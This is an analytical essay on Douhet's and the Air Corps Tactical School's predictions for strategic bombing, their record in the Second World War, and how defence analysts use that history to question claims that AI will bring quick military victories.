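# Interwar strategic bombing predictions as a warning about military AI

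## What Douhet and the Air Corps Tactical School promised

Strategic bombing is air attack on an enemy's cities, industry or government rather than its forces in the field. Between the world wars, a small number of officers came to believe it would transform war. The best known were Giulio Douhet, an Italian general, and the instructors of the Air Corps Tactical School, where the US Army trained its air officers. They predicted that bombers could win wars quickly and largely alone. In the Second World War, bombing did great damage and contributed to the Allied victory, but it did not win the war quickly or largely alone. Analysts of military AI now cite the episode against claims that AI will bring quick victories.

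Much of the argument depends on what "decisive" means. In the strong sense, a weapon is decisive if it can win a war quickly and largely without other forces. A weapon that contributes to a victory, even heavily, meets only a weaker standard.

### The trench deadlock

The theorists wanted to avoid another war like that of 1914–18, in which armies attacked fortified lines for years and gained very little ground. Italy's offensives against Austria had moved the front barely 30 miles by September 1917, according to an essay on the website Classics of Strategy. Douhet, an artilleryman who had commanded one of the first army air units, watched this with growing anger. In December 1914 he had already called for 500 bombers able to drop 125 tons a day on Austrian or German soil, according to Air & Space Forces Association's *Douhet* (2011). His attacks on the high command earned him a court-martial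 and a year in prison. He published his main book in 1921 and enlarged it in 1927. Most English readers know it through Douhet's *The Command of the Air* (2019), which includes three later pieces.

Douhet explained the deadlock with simple arithmetic. Suppose one soldier is in a trench behind barbed wire, and attackers need a minute to reach him across open ground. If his musket fires once a minute, two attackers are enough, since he can hit only one of them. If his rifle fires thirty times a minute, it takes thirty-one. Every improvement in firearms therefore helped the defender, and Douhet expected the next war on land to be as static as the last.

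Douhet also concluded that the speed of destruction mattered. The warring nations had absorbed enormous losses because the losses came slowly enough to be replaced. He thought half as much destruction would have ended the war if it had come within three months, and a quarter if it had come within eight days. An army stuck in front of a trench could not do that much damage so quickly, but aircraft could fly over the trench.

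### Douhet's argument

The theory runs in five steps.

1. Nobody can stop bombers. They can come from any direction, so a defender with twenty places to protect needs a force as large as the attacker's at each one, or twenty times the attacker's strength in all. Fighters waiting on the ground seldom take off in time. Douhet likened anti-aircraft gunners to a man chasing a homing pigeon on a bicycle.
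2. Command of the air comes first. Douhet meant a state of affairs in which one side can fly and the other cannot. The way to reach it is to bomb airfields and aircraft factories, the "nests and eggs", since a search for the enemy's planes in the open sky may find nothing. He allowed an exception where the enemy's air force is too weak to be worth the trouble.
3. Cities are the target. The list takes in factories, railway junctions, public buildings and districts where people live. Explosives demolish the buildings, incendiaries set fire to them, and poison gas keeps the firefighters away.
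4. Civilians break. A regiment may fight on after losing two-thirds of its men, but factory workers scatter once a bomb has wrecked a single machine shop.
5. Governments yield. The people rise up and demand peace, in Douhet's telling before their army and navy have had time to mobilise.

The last two steps make this a theory of morale bombing, which means bombing civilians so that they will press their government to surrender. Classics of Strategy quotes Edward Warner, an aeronautical engineer who wrote an early study of Douhet and found that the theory rested on two assumptions: that no effective defence against aircraft was in sight, and that bombing would shatter civilian morale. Many people outside the air forces shared the first assumption. Stanley Baldwin told the British Parliament in 1932 that "the bomber will always get through".

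Douhet accepted that if neither side can defend itself, both will suffer. He wrote that a nation should resign itself to the enemy's bombs and put everything into dropping more of its own. In 1929 he urged the government to prepare Italians morally to face air attack without flinching. But if preparation can harden Italians, it can also harden their enemies, and then the fourth step no longer holds.

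Douhet presented the bomber as decisive in the strong sense. In the part added for the second edition, he wrote that an air force that wins command of the air, and still has enough bombers to crush the enemy's resistance, wins the war whatever happens on the surface. Under criticism, he qualified this claim in 1929, distinguishing the decisive factor from the sole factor and saying that the army and navy would share in the victory by holding their lines. He also denied having promised a collapse within two weeks. His denial was literally true, but in the 1921 text he described a strong air force bringing an unprepared enemy to complete collapse "in a very few days".

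### The arithmetic of a destroyed city

Douhet supported the third step with a calculation, starting from the assumption that 100 kilograms of explosive, incendiary or gas will destroy everything within 25 metres. He took as his standard target a circle 500 metres across. Its radius is ten times as large, so its area is a hundred times as large, and it needs 100 × 100 kilograms, or 10 tons. The casing makes up about half the weight of a bomb, which brings the load to 20 tons. A bomber of the day could carry 2 tons. Ten bombers therefore make one "unit of bombardment", able to wipe out one such circle in one flight. Larger targets scale with the square of their width:

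| Width of target | Units | Bombers | Bombs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 m | 1 | 10 | 20 tons |
| 1,000 m | 4 | 40 | 80 tons |
| 1,500 m | 9 | 90 | 180 tons |
| 2,000 m | 16 | 160 | 320 tons |

Douhet concluded that a thousand bombers, divided into a hundred units, could destroy fifty city centres a day if half of them flew each day.

The multiplication is correct, but the bombs would have to be placed almost perfectly. A hundred small circles with the same total area as the large one can cover it only if they neither overlap nor leave gaps, which is impossible for circles. If the crews scattered their hundred bombs at random, about 37 per cent of the ground would be untouched, and bringing that below 5 per cent would take roughly three times as many bombs. These figures assume that no bomber gets lost, misses the city or is shot down by a fighter. Douhet did ask for crews trained to spread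 their bombs evenly, and he left the exact ratio to experience, but he still claimed "mathematical certainty" that a target within the circle would be destroyed.

Douhet had one real case to compare with the formula. Austro-Hungarian aircraft attacked Treviso, a town about a kilometre across, 32 times between April 1916 and October 1918. By his estimate they dropped about 75 tons of bombs, close to the 80 tons that the formula prescribes for a town of that size. Douhet argued that Treviso survived because the bombs fell about fifty at a time, which gave the townspeople time to put out the fires and leave, and that the same load in a single day would have killed nearly everyone. He may have been right about the value of concentration, but he may also have greatly overestimated the power of a bomb, and the evidence from Treviso isn't enough to tell which.

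### The industrial web

The American theory came from the Air Corps Tactical School, which opened at Langley Field, Virginia, in 1920 with nine instructors and eight students, and moved to Maxwell Field, Alabama, in 1931. The Army wanted it to teach officers how to support ground troops. According to Air & Space Forces Association's *The Tactical School* (2003), a circle of its staff and students, whom later writers nicknamed the "bomber mafia", instead developed the industrial web theory. It held that destroying a few key points would paralyse a modern economy.

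1. A modern economy depends on a few points. Railways, oil refineries, electric power and water supply feed everything else, including the armed forces.
2. Bombers can find these points and hit them from high altitude in daylight. The instructors had in mind the Norden bombsight and, from 1935, the four-engined B-17.
3. The bombers need no fighter escort. They flew almost as fast as the fighters of the early 1930s, and the school taught that whatever losses they took would not decide the matter.
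4. Once the key points are gone, the enemy loses the capability and the will to fight.

The third step, that bombers needed no escort, was convenient because no fighter of the time had the range to accompany them. If the instructors had thought escort necessary, their plan would have required aircraft the Air Corps didn't have. The first step is an economic claim, and its truth depends on an enemy's spare capacity, the size of its stocks and how fast it can repair a power station.

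In July 1941 President Roosevelt asked the Army and Navy what it would take to defeat Germany and its allies. Four men from the school's circle, Harold George, Haywood Hansell, Laurence Kuter and Kenneth Walker, wrote the air portion of the reply. Their plan of August 1941, AWPD-1, turned the web into a list of 154 targets in Germany, including power stations, railway centres and synthetic oil plants, which nearly 7,000 bombers were to destroy in about six months. According to the Air & Space Forces Association, the whole programme came to 251 combat groups, 105,467 aircraft and 2,164,916 airmen. The government accepted these numbers almost automatically, though they might have seemed insane a year earlier. No American bomber force had yet tested any of the four steps in war.

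Both theories assumed that bombers could not be stopped. Douhet wanted to terrorize the population, a plan that would fail if frightened people kept going to work. He considered accuracy unimportant because his targets were so large. The Americans wanted to shut down industry, so their plan would fail if the bombers missed or the factories found another source of power. The two theories overlapped somewhat, since Douhet also proposed bombing factories and the Americans also spoke of the enemy's will. But according to the historian Phillip Meilinger, cited in the Air & Space Forces Association's profile of Douhet, nobody in the American air hierarchy of the 1930s advocated attacks on civilians. They rejected the idea on military, legal and humanitarian grounds.

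The ideas of Billy Mitchell, an American brigadier general, shaped the school more than Douhet's did. Mitchell campaigned for an independent air force built around the bomber and was court-martialed in 1925 for publicly attacking his superiors. Hugh Trenchard, who led Britain's Royal Air Force through the 1920s, shared Douhet's belief that civilians would not withstand bombing.

### Why confidence ran ahead of the evidence

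Neither theory had much experience behind it. Air forces had bombed cities in the First World War, but only in small raids. Douhet dismissed this evidence, the only evidence there was, arguing that commanders had used aircraft without any guiding idea and so the war could teach "less than nothing" about what aircraft could do. He still used stories from the war when they suited him, such as the panic at Brescia, where a mourner at a funeral for bombing victims mistook a bird for an enemy plane. The Americans had field exercises. Henry Arnold, later the wartime chief of the Army Air Forces, reported after manoeuvres on the West Coast that fighters could not intercept the new bombers. Such an exercise can be used to compare speeds, but it reveals little about what happens when the fighters are newer and the defenders have organised themselves to meet a raid.

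The airmen also stood to gain if bombers could win wars alone. As long as aircraft scouted for armies and strafed trenches, army officers had a good case for commanding them. A bomber that could win a war by itself was the best argument for a separate service with its own budget. Mitchell's followers at the school understood this, and they sought the job of defending the American coast, which the Navy regarded as its own. The Air & Space Forces Association's history of the school calls that mission "almost a ruse" for getting a long-range bomber fleet.

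Douhet calculated that a thousand bombers would cost about as much as one battleship and could drop 2,000 tons of bombs in a single flight, while all thirty British battleships firing together threw 195 tons of shells. He proposed to shrink the army and navy as the air force grew. In the preface of 1927, he admitted that he had held back in 1921 to avoid offending people in high places.

None of this makes the theories false, and there is little reason to doubt that these men believed what they taught. But it helps explain why they did not look for flaws in their theories. Because money was short, the Air Corps put off buying modern fighters, which might have shown that its bombers were vulnerable.

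### The dissenters

Many officers disagreed. John Pershing, who had commanded the American army in France, held that an air force acting alone could not win a war, then or in the foreseeable future. Most senior soldiers shared this view, though they also had an interest in protecting their budgets.

Claire Chennault was harder to dismiss, because he was an airman and taught fighter tactics at the school. He argued that unescorted bombers would become extremely vulnerable once an enemy combined advanced fighters with a central system for directing them. Douhet and the Americans had assumed that fighters would arrive too late or not at all, which was the weakest point in their case for the bomber. Chennault saw getting fighters there in time as a problem of organisation that somebody would solve. He told the Air Corps leadership that Arnold's report on the manoeuvres was biased against fighters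 and had missed the improvements they needed, but Arnold's side won the argument.

In Italy the debate filled the professional journals. General Amedeo Mecozzi wanted aircraft to work with the army and navy. Italo Balbo, who ran the Italian air force, said he saw merit in both Mecozzi's school and Douhet's and took something from each. An engineer named Attal reminded Douhet that at sea new armour had followed every new shell, and that no weapon had kept its initial advantage. Douhet replied that he was talking about a new means of war and not merely a new element, which hardly answers the point. The naval officer Giuseppe Fioravanzo objected that an air force strong on the first day might shrink through wear and losses. Pixley (2005), in *False Gospel for Airpower Strategy*, thinks Fioravanzo had found a vital weakness and that Douhet responded with "unconvincing hand waving".

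General Ettore Bastico argued for a balance among the three services. Douhet answered with an equation in which a country's fighting value is the product of its spending on the army, navy and air force, A × N × AF. He said that to get the most from a fixed total, a country should give the most to the air force and the least to the other two. But the product of three numbers with a fixed sum is greatest when they are equal, so the formula supports Bastico. With twelve units to spend, 4 × 4 × 4 gives 64, while 1 × 1 × 10 gives 10.

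### A theory for Italy or for everyone?

Scholars disagree about whether Douhet meant his claims to apply beyond Italy. Bernard Brodie, the American nuclear strategist, thought his ideas "much too big" for the military problems of one second-class power. He cited Douhet's last work, which describes an imaginary war that Germany fights against France and Belgium while Italy plays no part. Warner and the historian Claudio Segrè thought Douhet was addressing Italy's particular problems, and Pixley agrees with them. Italy had the Alps, which a modest army could hold, and a narrow sea that land-based bombers could cover. Pixley thinks even the imaginary war fits this reading, because Douhet gave its armies a short fortified frontier that served the same purpose as the Alps.

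Pixley has the stronger quotations, but they concern Douhet's advice on how a country should divide its forces. Answering critics in 1929, Douhet wrote that his theories "should not be considered applicable to all countries" and that he would probably reach other conclusions about a war between Japan and the United States. His advice that a country should defend on the ground and concentrate its strength in the air depends on having mountains, but the claims behind it, that no defence can stop bombers and that a city's people will break under them, do not. When he asked his readers in 1921 to imagine bombs falling on the centre of a great city, he named London and Paris before Rome.

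## How the predictions fared in the Second World War

Between 1939 and 1945 the British, German and American air forces all tried some version of what the theorists had proposed, and their records make it possible to check each premise separately. Much of the evidence comes from the United States Strategic Bombing Survey (1945), which the US government set up in November 1944 to find out what the bombing had achieved. Its staff of about 1,150, led by civilian directors, inspected several hundred German factories and towns, collected production records and questioned nearly all the surviving German leaders, but could not visit targets in Soviet-held territory.

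The Allies never planned to win by bombing alone, though some British and American airmen thought it possible. The overall plan was to invade western Europe in the spring of 1944, and commanders more than once diverted bombers from the campaign against Germany to support the armies.

### Getting through

In a 1940 lecture quoted by West (1999) in *Warden and the Air Corps Tactical School*, the instructor Muir Fairchild taught that "no barrier can be interposed to shield the civil populace" against aircraft. That summer the Royal Air Force (RAF) was operating such a barrier. Radar stations along the British coast detected approaching German formations, and ground controllers directed fighters to meet them. The fighters no longer had to patrol in the hope of finding bombers, and the newest were much faster than any German bomber. By the autumn the Germans had largely switched to bombing at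 night, when bombers could still get through. Douglas (1948), who took over Britain's fighters that November, calls the night bomber the most urgent problem the defences then faced in his official despatch, *Air Operations by Fighter Command*.

The RAF had already learned the same lesson over Germany. It lost up to half the force sent on its early daylight raids, according to War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives*, an essay by the intelligence historian Mark Stout. The head of Bomber Command calculated that more such raids would kill the skilled crews he needed for the better aircraft to come. The British also switched to night bombing.

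The Americans began bombing from England in August 1942, still expecting heavily armed bombers in close formation to defend themselves. On 17 August 1943 they sent 200 B-17s against the ball-bearing plants at Schweinfurt and lost 36 (18 per cent). On 14 October they sent 228, beyond the range of their escorts, and lost 62 (27 per cent), with another 138 damaged. At the October rate, a force that flew three missions without replacements would lose about three-fifths of its aircraft. Chennault had warned of this danger. The Americans suspended deep raids without escort and did not attack Schweinfurt again for four months.

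A long-range fighter, the P-51 Mustang, rescued the campaign. It arrived in December 1943, and early in 1944 commanders told escort pilots to seek out German fighters wherever they could instead of staying close to the bombers. The Americans claimed to have destroyed more than 1,100 German fighters in each of the first three months of the year. Such claims are usually too high, but Germany was also losing experienced pilots whom it could not quickly replace. By the spring its fighters no longer offered effective opposition. German air generals told the Survey that they had 80 operational aircraft to oppose the Normandy landings.

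The Allies had won command of the air, as Douhet said they must, but mostly through air combat rather than by bombing the "nests and eggs". Their bombers hit every known German aircraft plant in the weeks from late February 1944, yet Germany took delivery of 39,807 aircraft that year, up from 15,596 in 1942. Bombing contributed by forcing German fighters to defend its targets, and later by cutting off their fuel. By the end of the war in Europe the two Allied air forces had lost some 158,500 men and more than 40,000 aircraft.

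### Hitting the target

Flying at night protected the British bombers from fighters but made their targets hard to see. For a time nobody knew how serious this problem was, because the only evidence was the crews' own reports. In the summer of 1941 an aide to Winston Churchill asked David Bensusan-Butt, a young civil servant, to check those reports against photographs. Butt examined more than 600 pictures, taken by cameras under the bombers as the bombs fell during 100 raids in June and July.

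The Butt Report of 18 August 1941 found that only one in three of the aircraft recorded as attacking their target had come within five miles of it. The figure was two in three over the French ports, but one in ten over the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region. These figures exclude the many crews who did not attack. Douhet had expected ten bombers to destroy a circle 500 metres in diameter, which has about a thousandth of the area of a circle five miles in radius.

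RAF commanders objected that the weather had been poor and that Butt had covered only a tenth of the sorties. Postwar studies supported Butt, finding that 49 per cent of the bombs dropped between May 1940 and May 1941 had landed in open country. New equipment helped only gradually. Gee, a radio navigation aid, could only place a crew somewhere within a diamond three to four miles long and half a mile across at its widest. In April 1942 the RAF sent 69 aircraft to Cologne with orders to bomb by Gee alone. Some bombs hit the city and others fell up to ten miles away, according to Canada's official history of its airmen in the war.

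The RAF responded by targeting whole cities, which crews could often find even when they could not find a factory. Its aim shifted from wrecking German industry to wearing down the workers by destroying their homes and keeping them awake. The British adopted morale bombing largely because they could not hit smaller targets accurately. In September 1941 the air staff calculated that 4,000 bombers could destroy 43 German towns, and its chief, Charles Portal, argued that such a force could win the war in six months. Churchill doubted it. The staff then said that bombing would at least weaken Germany enough for a British army to return to the Continent, retreating from the strong sense of "decisive" to the weaker one.

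American crews had trained for precision bombing in clear skies with nobody shooting at them. Over Germany, the Survey found, only about 20 per cent of the bombs aimed at precision targets fell within 1,000 feet of the aiming point. Cloud, industrial haze and smoke screens hid the factories, and anti-aircraft fire discouraged a long, steady approach. The school's mistake about escorts made its mistake about accuracy worse, because German fighters forced the bombers into defensive formations that spread their bombs too widely for a small target.

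Mets (2001) writes in *The Long Search for a Surgical Strike* that the interwar theorists paid little attention to bombs, aiming equipment or the intelligence needed to pick a target. The US Navy had developed the Norden bombsight to hit moving ships, and the air force adopted it almost as an afterthought.

Bombing accuracy did improve, reaching a peak in February 1945, when 70 per cent of bombs fell within 1,000 feet of the aiming point. The RAF, with better navigation, returned to industrial targets in the second half of 1944 and hit them well. By then German fighters no longer offered much resistance.

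### The German economy

Ball bearings looked like an ideal test of the industrial web theory, because German industry could not do without them and about half the supply came from around Schweinfurt. The first raid cut September's output there to 35 per cent of its earlier level. Even so, the Survey found no evidence that the attacks measurably affected essential war production.

The Germans coped with the damage by drawing on large stocks and redesigning equipment to use other types of bearing. An official with unlimited priority for men and materials also moved production to scattered sites. Much of the machinery could be moved because bombs wrecked factory buildings far more often than the machine tools inside, and the pause after the October raid gave him time. By the autumn of 1944 output was back to its old level.

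The industrial web theory assumed that an economy had little spare capacity, but Germany had a great deal. Its leaders had planned for a short war, and in September 1941 Hitler was so sure he had beaten the Soviet Union that he ordered large cuts in war production. Most factories ran a single shift. When the war dragged on, Albert Speer, armaments minister from early 1942, roughly tripled arms output by removing waste. Tank production did not peak until December 1944.

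Defenders of the bombing can argue that rising output is weaker evidence against it than it seems, because what Germany would have built without the bombing cannot be found in production records. The Survey estimated that early attacks on tank plants reduced output by several hundred vehicles, compared with 14,000 produced. Germany also put 40 per cent of its war production into its air force, increasingly into fighters for home defence, and kept guns and crews at home that its armies could have used at the front. In 1942 the British scientist Henry Tizard accepted that bombing tied down German resources, but he argued that a much smaller offensive would tie down just as many. His objection carries weight for the early years but much less for 1944, when small raids would not have drawn German fighters into the air to be destroyed.

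The attacks on oil, which began in May 1944, came closest to what the Tactical School had imagined. Germany made nearly all its aviation fuel in a few synthetic oil plants. Their total output fell from 316,000 tons a month to 107,000 in June and 17,000 in September, and their output of aviation fuel fell from 175,000 tons in April to 5,000 in September. The plants also supplied nitrogen for explosives, and the shortage led the Germans to start filling shells partly with rock salt. Early in 1945 they massed 1,200 tanks on the Vistula to stop the Soviet advance, but the tanks had no fuel and Soviet troops overran them.

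Bombers had to attack an oil plant repeatedly to keep it shut. At Leuna, the largest, several thousand workers had production going again about ten days after the first raid. The bombers returned, and the workers repaired the plant again. Holding Leuna's average output to 9 per cent of capacity took 22 attacks, 6,552 bomber flights and 18,328 tons of bombs over a year.

From September 1944 the air forces also hit railway yards, bridges and canals in Germany itself. The number of railway wagons loaded each week fell from about 900,000 in August to 214,000 in early March 1945. Coal made up about 40 per cent of the railways' traffic, and without it steelworks stopped and locomotives stood idle. The Survey called these attacks the decisive blow to the German economy.

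These results show that the industrial web theory was partly right, since all the other industries did depend on some key ones. But the Americans needed two years of war to find the right ones and build a force big enough to attack them repeatedly. In the second half of 1944 the Allies dropped 481,400 tons on Germany, more than three times the total for all of 1943. The ground war also helped the bombing campaign. The Soviet army took the Romanian oilfields in August 1944, and the railway campaign grew out of the attacks that had cut off the Normandy beaches.

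AWPD-1 listed power stations as targets, but the Allies never made them a priority, partly because they believed Germany could switch electricity from one region to another. The Survey concluded that this belief was wrong. Destroying 45 large plants would have removed almost 40 per cent of Germany's generating capacity. The planners may have passed over a better target than most of those they chose because they lacked intelligence about Germany's power system.

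### Civilians under bombing

The Blitz, the German night attacks on British cities from September 1940 to May 1941, was the first long trial of morale bombing and killed more than 40,000 people. British civilians did not press their government to surrender, and War on the Rocks notes that their morale seemed to rise. The physiologist and MP A. V. Hill told Parliament in 1942 that the worst month of the Blitz had reduced production about as much as the Easter holidays did. British planners nevertheless expected Germans to react differently.

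Germany suffered far more. Bombing killed at least 305,000 civilians, by the United States Strategic Bombing Survey's estimate, and made 7.5 million homeless. The Survey's *The Effects of Strategic Bombing on German Morale* (1947) draws on interviews with 3,711 German civilians in June and July 1945, captured letters, and the Nazi authorities' secret reports on public feeling. The interviews took place in 34 towns, ranging from places that had not been bombed to cities hit by almost 50,000 tons of bombs.

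The interviews contradict both Douhet and the popular idea that bombing only makes people more determined. Morale fell in bombed towns, where people were more fearful, more willing to surrender and less trusting of their leaders than people elsewhere. By the beginning of 1944 three-quarters of Germans thought the war was lost, though they blamed military defeats for this more than air raids. Morale differed most between towns that had escaped bombing and towns that had suffered a little of it, and the heaviest bombing left morale no lower than much lighter bombing did. According to the Survey, this was because heavy raids made people apathetic and easier to control, and because those with the lowest morale tended to leave. It concluded that light raids on as many places as possible would have lowered German morale more than concentrated attacks on a few cities.

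The interviewers worked for an occupying power and were asking weeks after the defeat, so some Germans may have exaggerated how early they gave up. The secret reports partly support the general picture, since Nazi officials had no motive to invent defeatism.

The predictions were wrong that despair would lead to surrender. Absenteeism rose late in the war, but most people went on working. The Survey judged that Germans would have voted, given the chance, to leave the war well before it ended, and it attributed their obedience largely to the police state. In 1944 the authorities arrested about one German in a thousand for a political offence.

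Hamburg is the best evidence for Douhet's view. Over three nights in July and August 1943, the RAF destroyed about a third of the city's houses and killed tens of thousands of people. Speer told Hitler that a series of such attacks might end the war quickly. The RAF went on to destroy one city after another, but no later raid on Germany produced the same shock.

### Japan

Japan is the strongest case for strategic bombing, because its government surrendered before any invasion of the home islands, with some 2,000,000 troops and 9,000 aircraft still there. American B-29s began attacking from the Mariana Islands in November 1944. At first they bombed factories from about 30,000 feet, and less than a tenth of their bombs hit the target area. On the night of 9 March 1945 they dropped incendiaries from around 7,000 feet and burned 15 square miles of Tokyo, killing or injuring about 185,000 people.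 Within ten days they had burned 31 square miles of four cities and lost 22 aircraft. By August they had destroyed about 40 per cent of the built-up area of 66 cities.

The bombing of Japan resembled what Douhet had described, down to the nearly helpless defences. But the bombers could reach Japan only because the navy, marines and army had captured the Marianas. Submarines, ships and aircraft had also sunk most of the merchant fleet on which Japan relied for oil, ore and food, so many of the refineries the B-29s destroyed had no oil to refine. In its 1946 Pacific report, the United States Strategic Bombing Survey estimated that this blockade alone would have cut war production to 40 or 50 per cent below its 1944 peak by August 1945.

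Japanese morale collapsed, but there was no revolt. The share of Japanese who thought their country could not win rose from 2 per cent in June 1944 to 68 per cent just before the surrender, and more than half of these named air attack as the main reason. The ruling group treated public opinion as one consideration among many. Still, several leaders said they gave up because the armed forces could no longer protect the population. This is closer to Douhet's fifth step, in which governments yield, than anything that happened in Germany.

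The atomic bombs' part in Japan's surrender is harder to settle. The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August and Nagasaki on 9 August, killing about 100,000 people. The Soviet Union also entered the war against Japan on 9 August. Japan's inner war council had split three to three over whether to accept the Allied terms, and it stayed split. The prime minister used the fear of more atomic bombs to bring in the Emperor, who decided to surrender. Some historians conclude that the bombs ended the war, while others give more weight to the Soviet attack because Japan had hoped Moscow would mediate a better peace.

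The Survey took a third view, that Japan would certainly have surrendered by the end of 1945, and probably before November, without the atomic bombs, Soviet entry into the war or a planned invasion. That is a strong claim about something that never happened. Its representatives had argued in June 1945, before studying Japan, that bombing and blockade could force a surrender without invasion. Japan's council also remained deadlocked after two atomic bombs and a Soviet attack, so it doesn't seem certain that it would have given in by the autumn without them.

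### What the war settled

Several predictions were false. Defenders could stop bombers, or at least make their losses too heavy to sustain, and bombers flying deep into Germany by day needed escorts. Bombed civilians in Britain, Germany and Japan did not force their governments to make peace, and bombing alone did not make any country collapse in days or weeks.

Other predictions came true, but late and with heavy losses. The Allies won command of the air, learned to hit industrial targets and brought the German economy close to collapse. AWPD-1 had allowed about six months for the main bombing programme. Overall German production held up until December 1944, more than two years after the first American raid from England, and by then Allied armies were on Germany's borders.

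How much bombing contributed to the victory is still disputed. The Survey wrote that "Allied air power was decisive in the war in Western Europe". Its reasons include the defeat of the U-boats and support for the invasion, so it was not claiming that strategic bombing alone won the war. It also admitted that the full effects of economic collapse had not reached the German front lines when Allied troops overran them. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The USSBS' Eye on Europe* points out that the Soviet army was destroying German divisions at an astonishing rate, and that the western Allies faced far fewer of them.

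*The Long Arm of the US Strategic Bombing Survey*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes the Survey's staff as financiers and professors whom the government recruited for their ignorance of air power. It also reports that some people think the Survey's findings have distorted opinion ever since. The philosopher A. C. Grayling argues that the Allied offensive failed to break German morale or will, but the historian Richard Overy complains that such verdicts too often rest on speculation instead of German records.

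Air power's advocates and opponents also disagree about whether the war tested the theory fairly. According to Mets, the advocates usually blamed disappointing results on commanders who had never fully adopted the doctrine, while the opponents blamed the doctrine. The diversion of bombers to North Africa and Normandy gives the advocates some support. But the unescorted raids on Schweinfurt followed the Tactical School's doctrine closely, and the burning of Hamburg was close to what Douhet had asked for. Brodie thought the war had tested Douhet's ideas as completely as Douhet could have wished.

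## How analysts apply the bombing record to military AI

Writers who cite the bombing record against high hopes for military AI warn of different dangers. Some fear that AI will tempt governments to start wars. Others think it will fail to win wars, or that armies will cut soldiers they turn out to need. These writers have had a new case to argue over since 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, using AI to help find targets.

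### What the Air Force expects of AI

The US Air Force published Doctrine Note 25-1, on AI, in 2025. In *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* (August 2026), the defence analyst John Arquilla quotes the note's prediction that AI "will supercharge" intelligence and surveillance by linking sensors that can find "needles in a haystack". He also quotes its warning that inaccurate data can "poison" AI systems and lead to "erroneous decisions".

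This claim is much smaller than Douhet's and concerns finding targets, a real weakness of the wartime campaigns. The Air Force is also cautious in its manual on strategic attack, revised in August 2025. Just Security's *Strategic Attack on Iran*, an analysis of the war's first five months, quotes the manual's admission that such attack alone "is not likely to achieve the desired outcomes". Official doctrine therefore no longer presents the bomber as decisive on its own.

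Air Force generals and other Pentagon officials, whom Arquilla does not name, told him in conversation that they hoped AI would be "a magic solution" to the poor record of strategic bombing. Arquilla's *In Iran, air power fails America once again* (April 2026) suggests that technologists may have convinced President Trump and the Pentagon's leaders that AI would finally make air power work as Billy Mitchell had promised. He offers this as a plausible explanation for the attack on Iran but gives no evidence of what anyone told the president.

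### The fear of an easy victory

Michael O'Hanlon, a defence analyst at the Brookings Institution, argues in Brookings' *Artificial intelligence, international security, and the risk of war* that aggressors often start wars believing they can win quickly and easily. This belief often rests on a new technology that the aggressor thinks it has mastered first. AI could encourage such a belief because it can speed up both the fighting and attacks on an enemy's command systems. A government that thought it was ahead in AI might expect to remove the other side's leaders before they could respond.

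Most of O'Hanlon's examples are about something other than bombers. In 1914 Germany trusted its railways and its war plan to defeat France quickly. In Vietnam the Americans expected helicopters and bombing to beat the Viet Cong, and in 2003 the Bush administration hoped that "shock and awe" would make Iraq easy. O'Hanlon includes Douhet and Mitchell because they expected bombing aimed at morale to work quickly. They fit awkwardly with the other examples because he does not show that faith in bombers led any government to start the Second World War. But they do support his narrower point that experts can badly misjudge how fast a new weapon will work.

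O'Hanlon concedes that rapid victories sometimes happen. But nearly all his cases are failures, so they cannot show how often a government that expects an easy victory gets one.

### Better at tactics than at strategy

Arquilla starts with Mitchell's 1925 claim that bombs and gas could cause "the complete evacuation and cessation of industry". Arquilla argues that American air campaigns since 1945 have repeatedly disappointed those who shared this hope. Bombers flattened Pyongyang and other North Korean cities, but the Korean War ended in a draw. The United States dropped more bombs on North Vietnam than had fallen on Nazi Germany, but still lost the war. In Afghanistan in 2001, the Taliban held out through several weeks of strategic bombing and fell only after aircraft began supporting local fighters and American special forces instead.

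Serbia is the hardest case for Arquilla. In 1999, after 78 days of bombing and no NATO invasion, Slobodan Milosevic agreed to withdraw his troops from Kosovo. Arquilla accepts that the bombing contributed but notes that it did negligible damage to Serbia's concealed ground forces. This may hurt his argument more than it helps, because if the army was largely intact, something else persuaded Milosevic. Candidates include the damage to Serbia itself, his diplomatic isolation and the threat of an invasion.

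A larger study supports Arquilla's general view. In *Bombing to Win*, the political scientist Robert Pape examined more than thirty air campaigns and concluded that bombing succeeds by attacking an enemy's military strategy, not its economy, people or leaders. In a later article for the US Air Force's journal *Æther*, Pape accepts that technology may sometimes let air power do most of the fighting in a war, but he says it would do so by striking armies in the field.

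Arquilla thinks AI will matter most in that kind of fighting. In Ukraine, one operator often guides several drones towards the battle area and picks out targets, then AI takes over for the final attack. AI can also finish an attack after Russian jamming has cut the radio link. According to Arquilla, these drones have helped slow the Russians so much that they advance less each day than the British did on the Somme in 1916. The drones seem to be helping to create the sort of deadlock that Douhet wanted aircraft to end.

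His other evidence is weaker because it comes from exercises. In 2020 an AI pilot called Falco beat an elite American pilot in all five simulated dogfights. In a 2019 wargame at Fort Benning, a small defending force that used AI to manage its reconnaissance defeated a much larger attacker. These results are promising, but the field exercises of the 1930s also made the unescorted bomber look better than it was.

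### Machines instead of soldiers

In *Ghost in the Machine*, published in the *Texas National Security Review*, Ferguson (2025) warns Western governments against cutting troops in the expectation that machines will replace them. The British Army has shrunk by 30 per cent since 2000, from 109,600 soldiers to 76,950, while Britain has spent more on unmanned systems. The American active-duty force of 1.28 million people in 2024 was about the size of the US Army alone in 1955. Ferguson accepts the use of drones but thinks a war for national survival between well-matched enemies will still require very large numbers of people.

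Ferguson's argument draws on more than the history of bombing. Its framework comes from Thucydides, the Greek historian who traced wars to fear, honour and interest. Its closest precedent is President Eisenhower's policy in the 1950s of relying on nuclear weapons to make up for a smaller army. Ferguson argues that these weapons proved useful in diplomacy but could neither deter nor win small wars. By 1961, President Kennedy wanted more flexible forces.

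Two parts of Ferguson's case are open to question. American forces fell 41,000 recruits short of their goals in 2023, so they may be using some machines because they lack people, not because they prefer machines. Ferguson also argues that killing people will remain the aim of war because human suffering has the greatest effect on political will. Douhet held a similar premise, but the suffering of German civilians did not make their government surrender.

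Ferguson shares O'Hanlon's fear that new weapons make wars easier to start. A public that expects to lose robots instead of soldiers may object less to the use of force. Hy Rothstein makes a similar point about aircraft in the Hoover Institution's *Does Coercive Bombing Work?* (November 2026), describing bombing as attractive to wealthy democracies that worry about casualties.

### The prophets' way of reasoning

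The historian Brett Holman (2013), in *Douhet and the Singularity*, compares the interwar prophets of strategic bombing with people who expect a technological singularity soon, when accelerating advances in technology, above all in AI, will change society beyond recognition. He uses a phrase from Douhet's biographer Thomas Hippler, "ahistorical historicism", for the habit of declaring that the past is no guide to the future, then predicting the future by extending a past trend.

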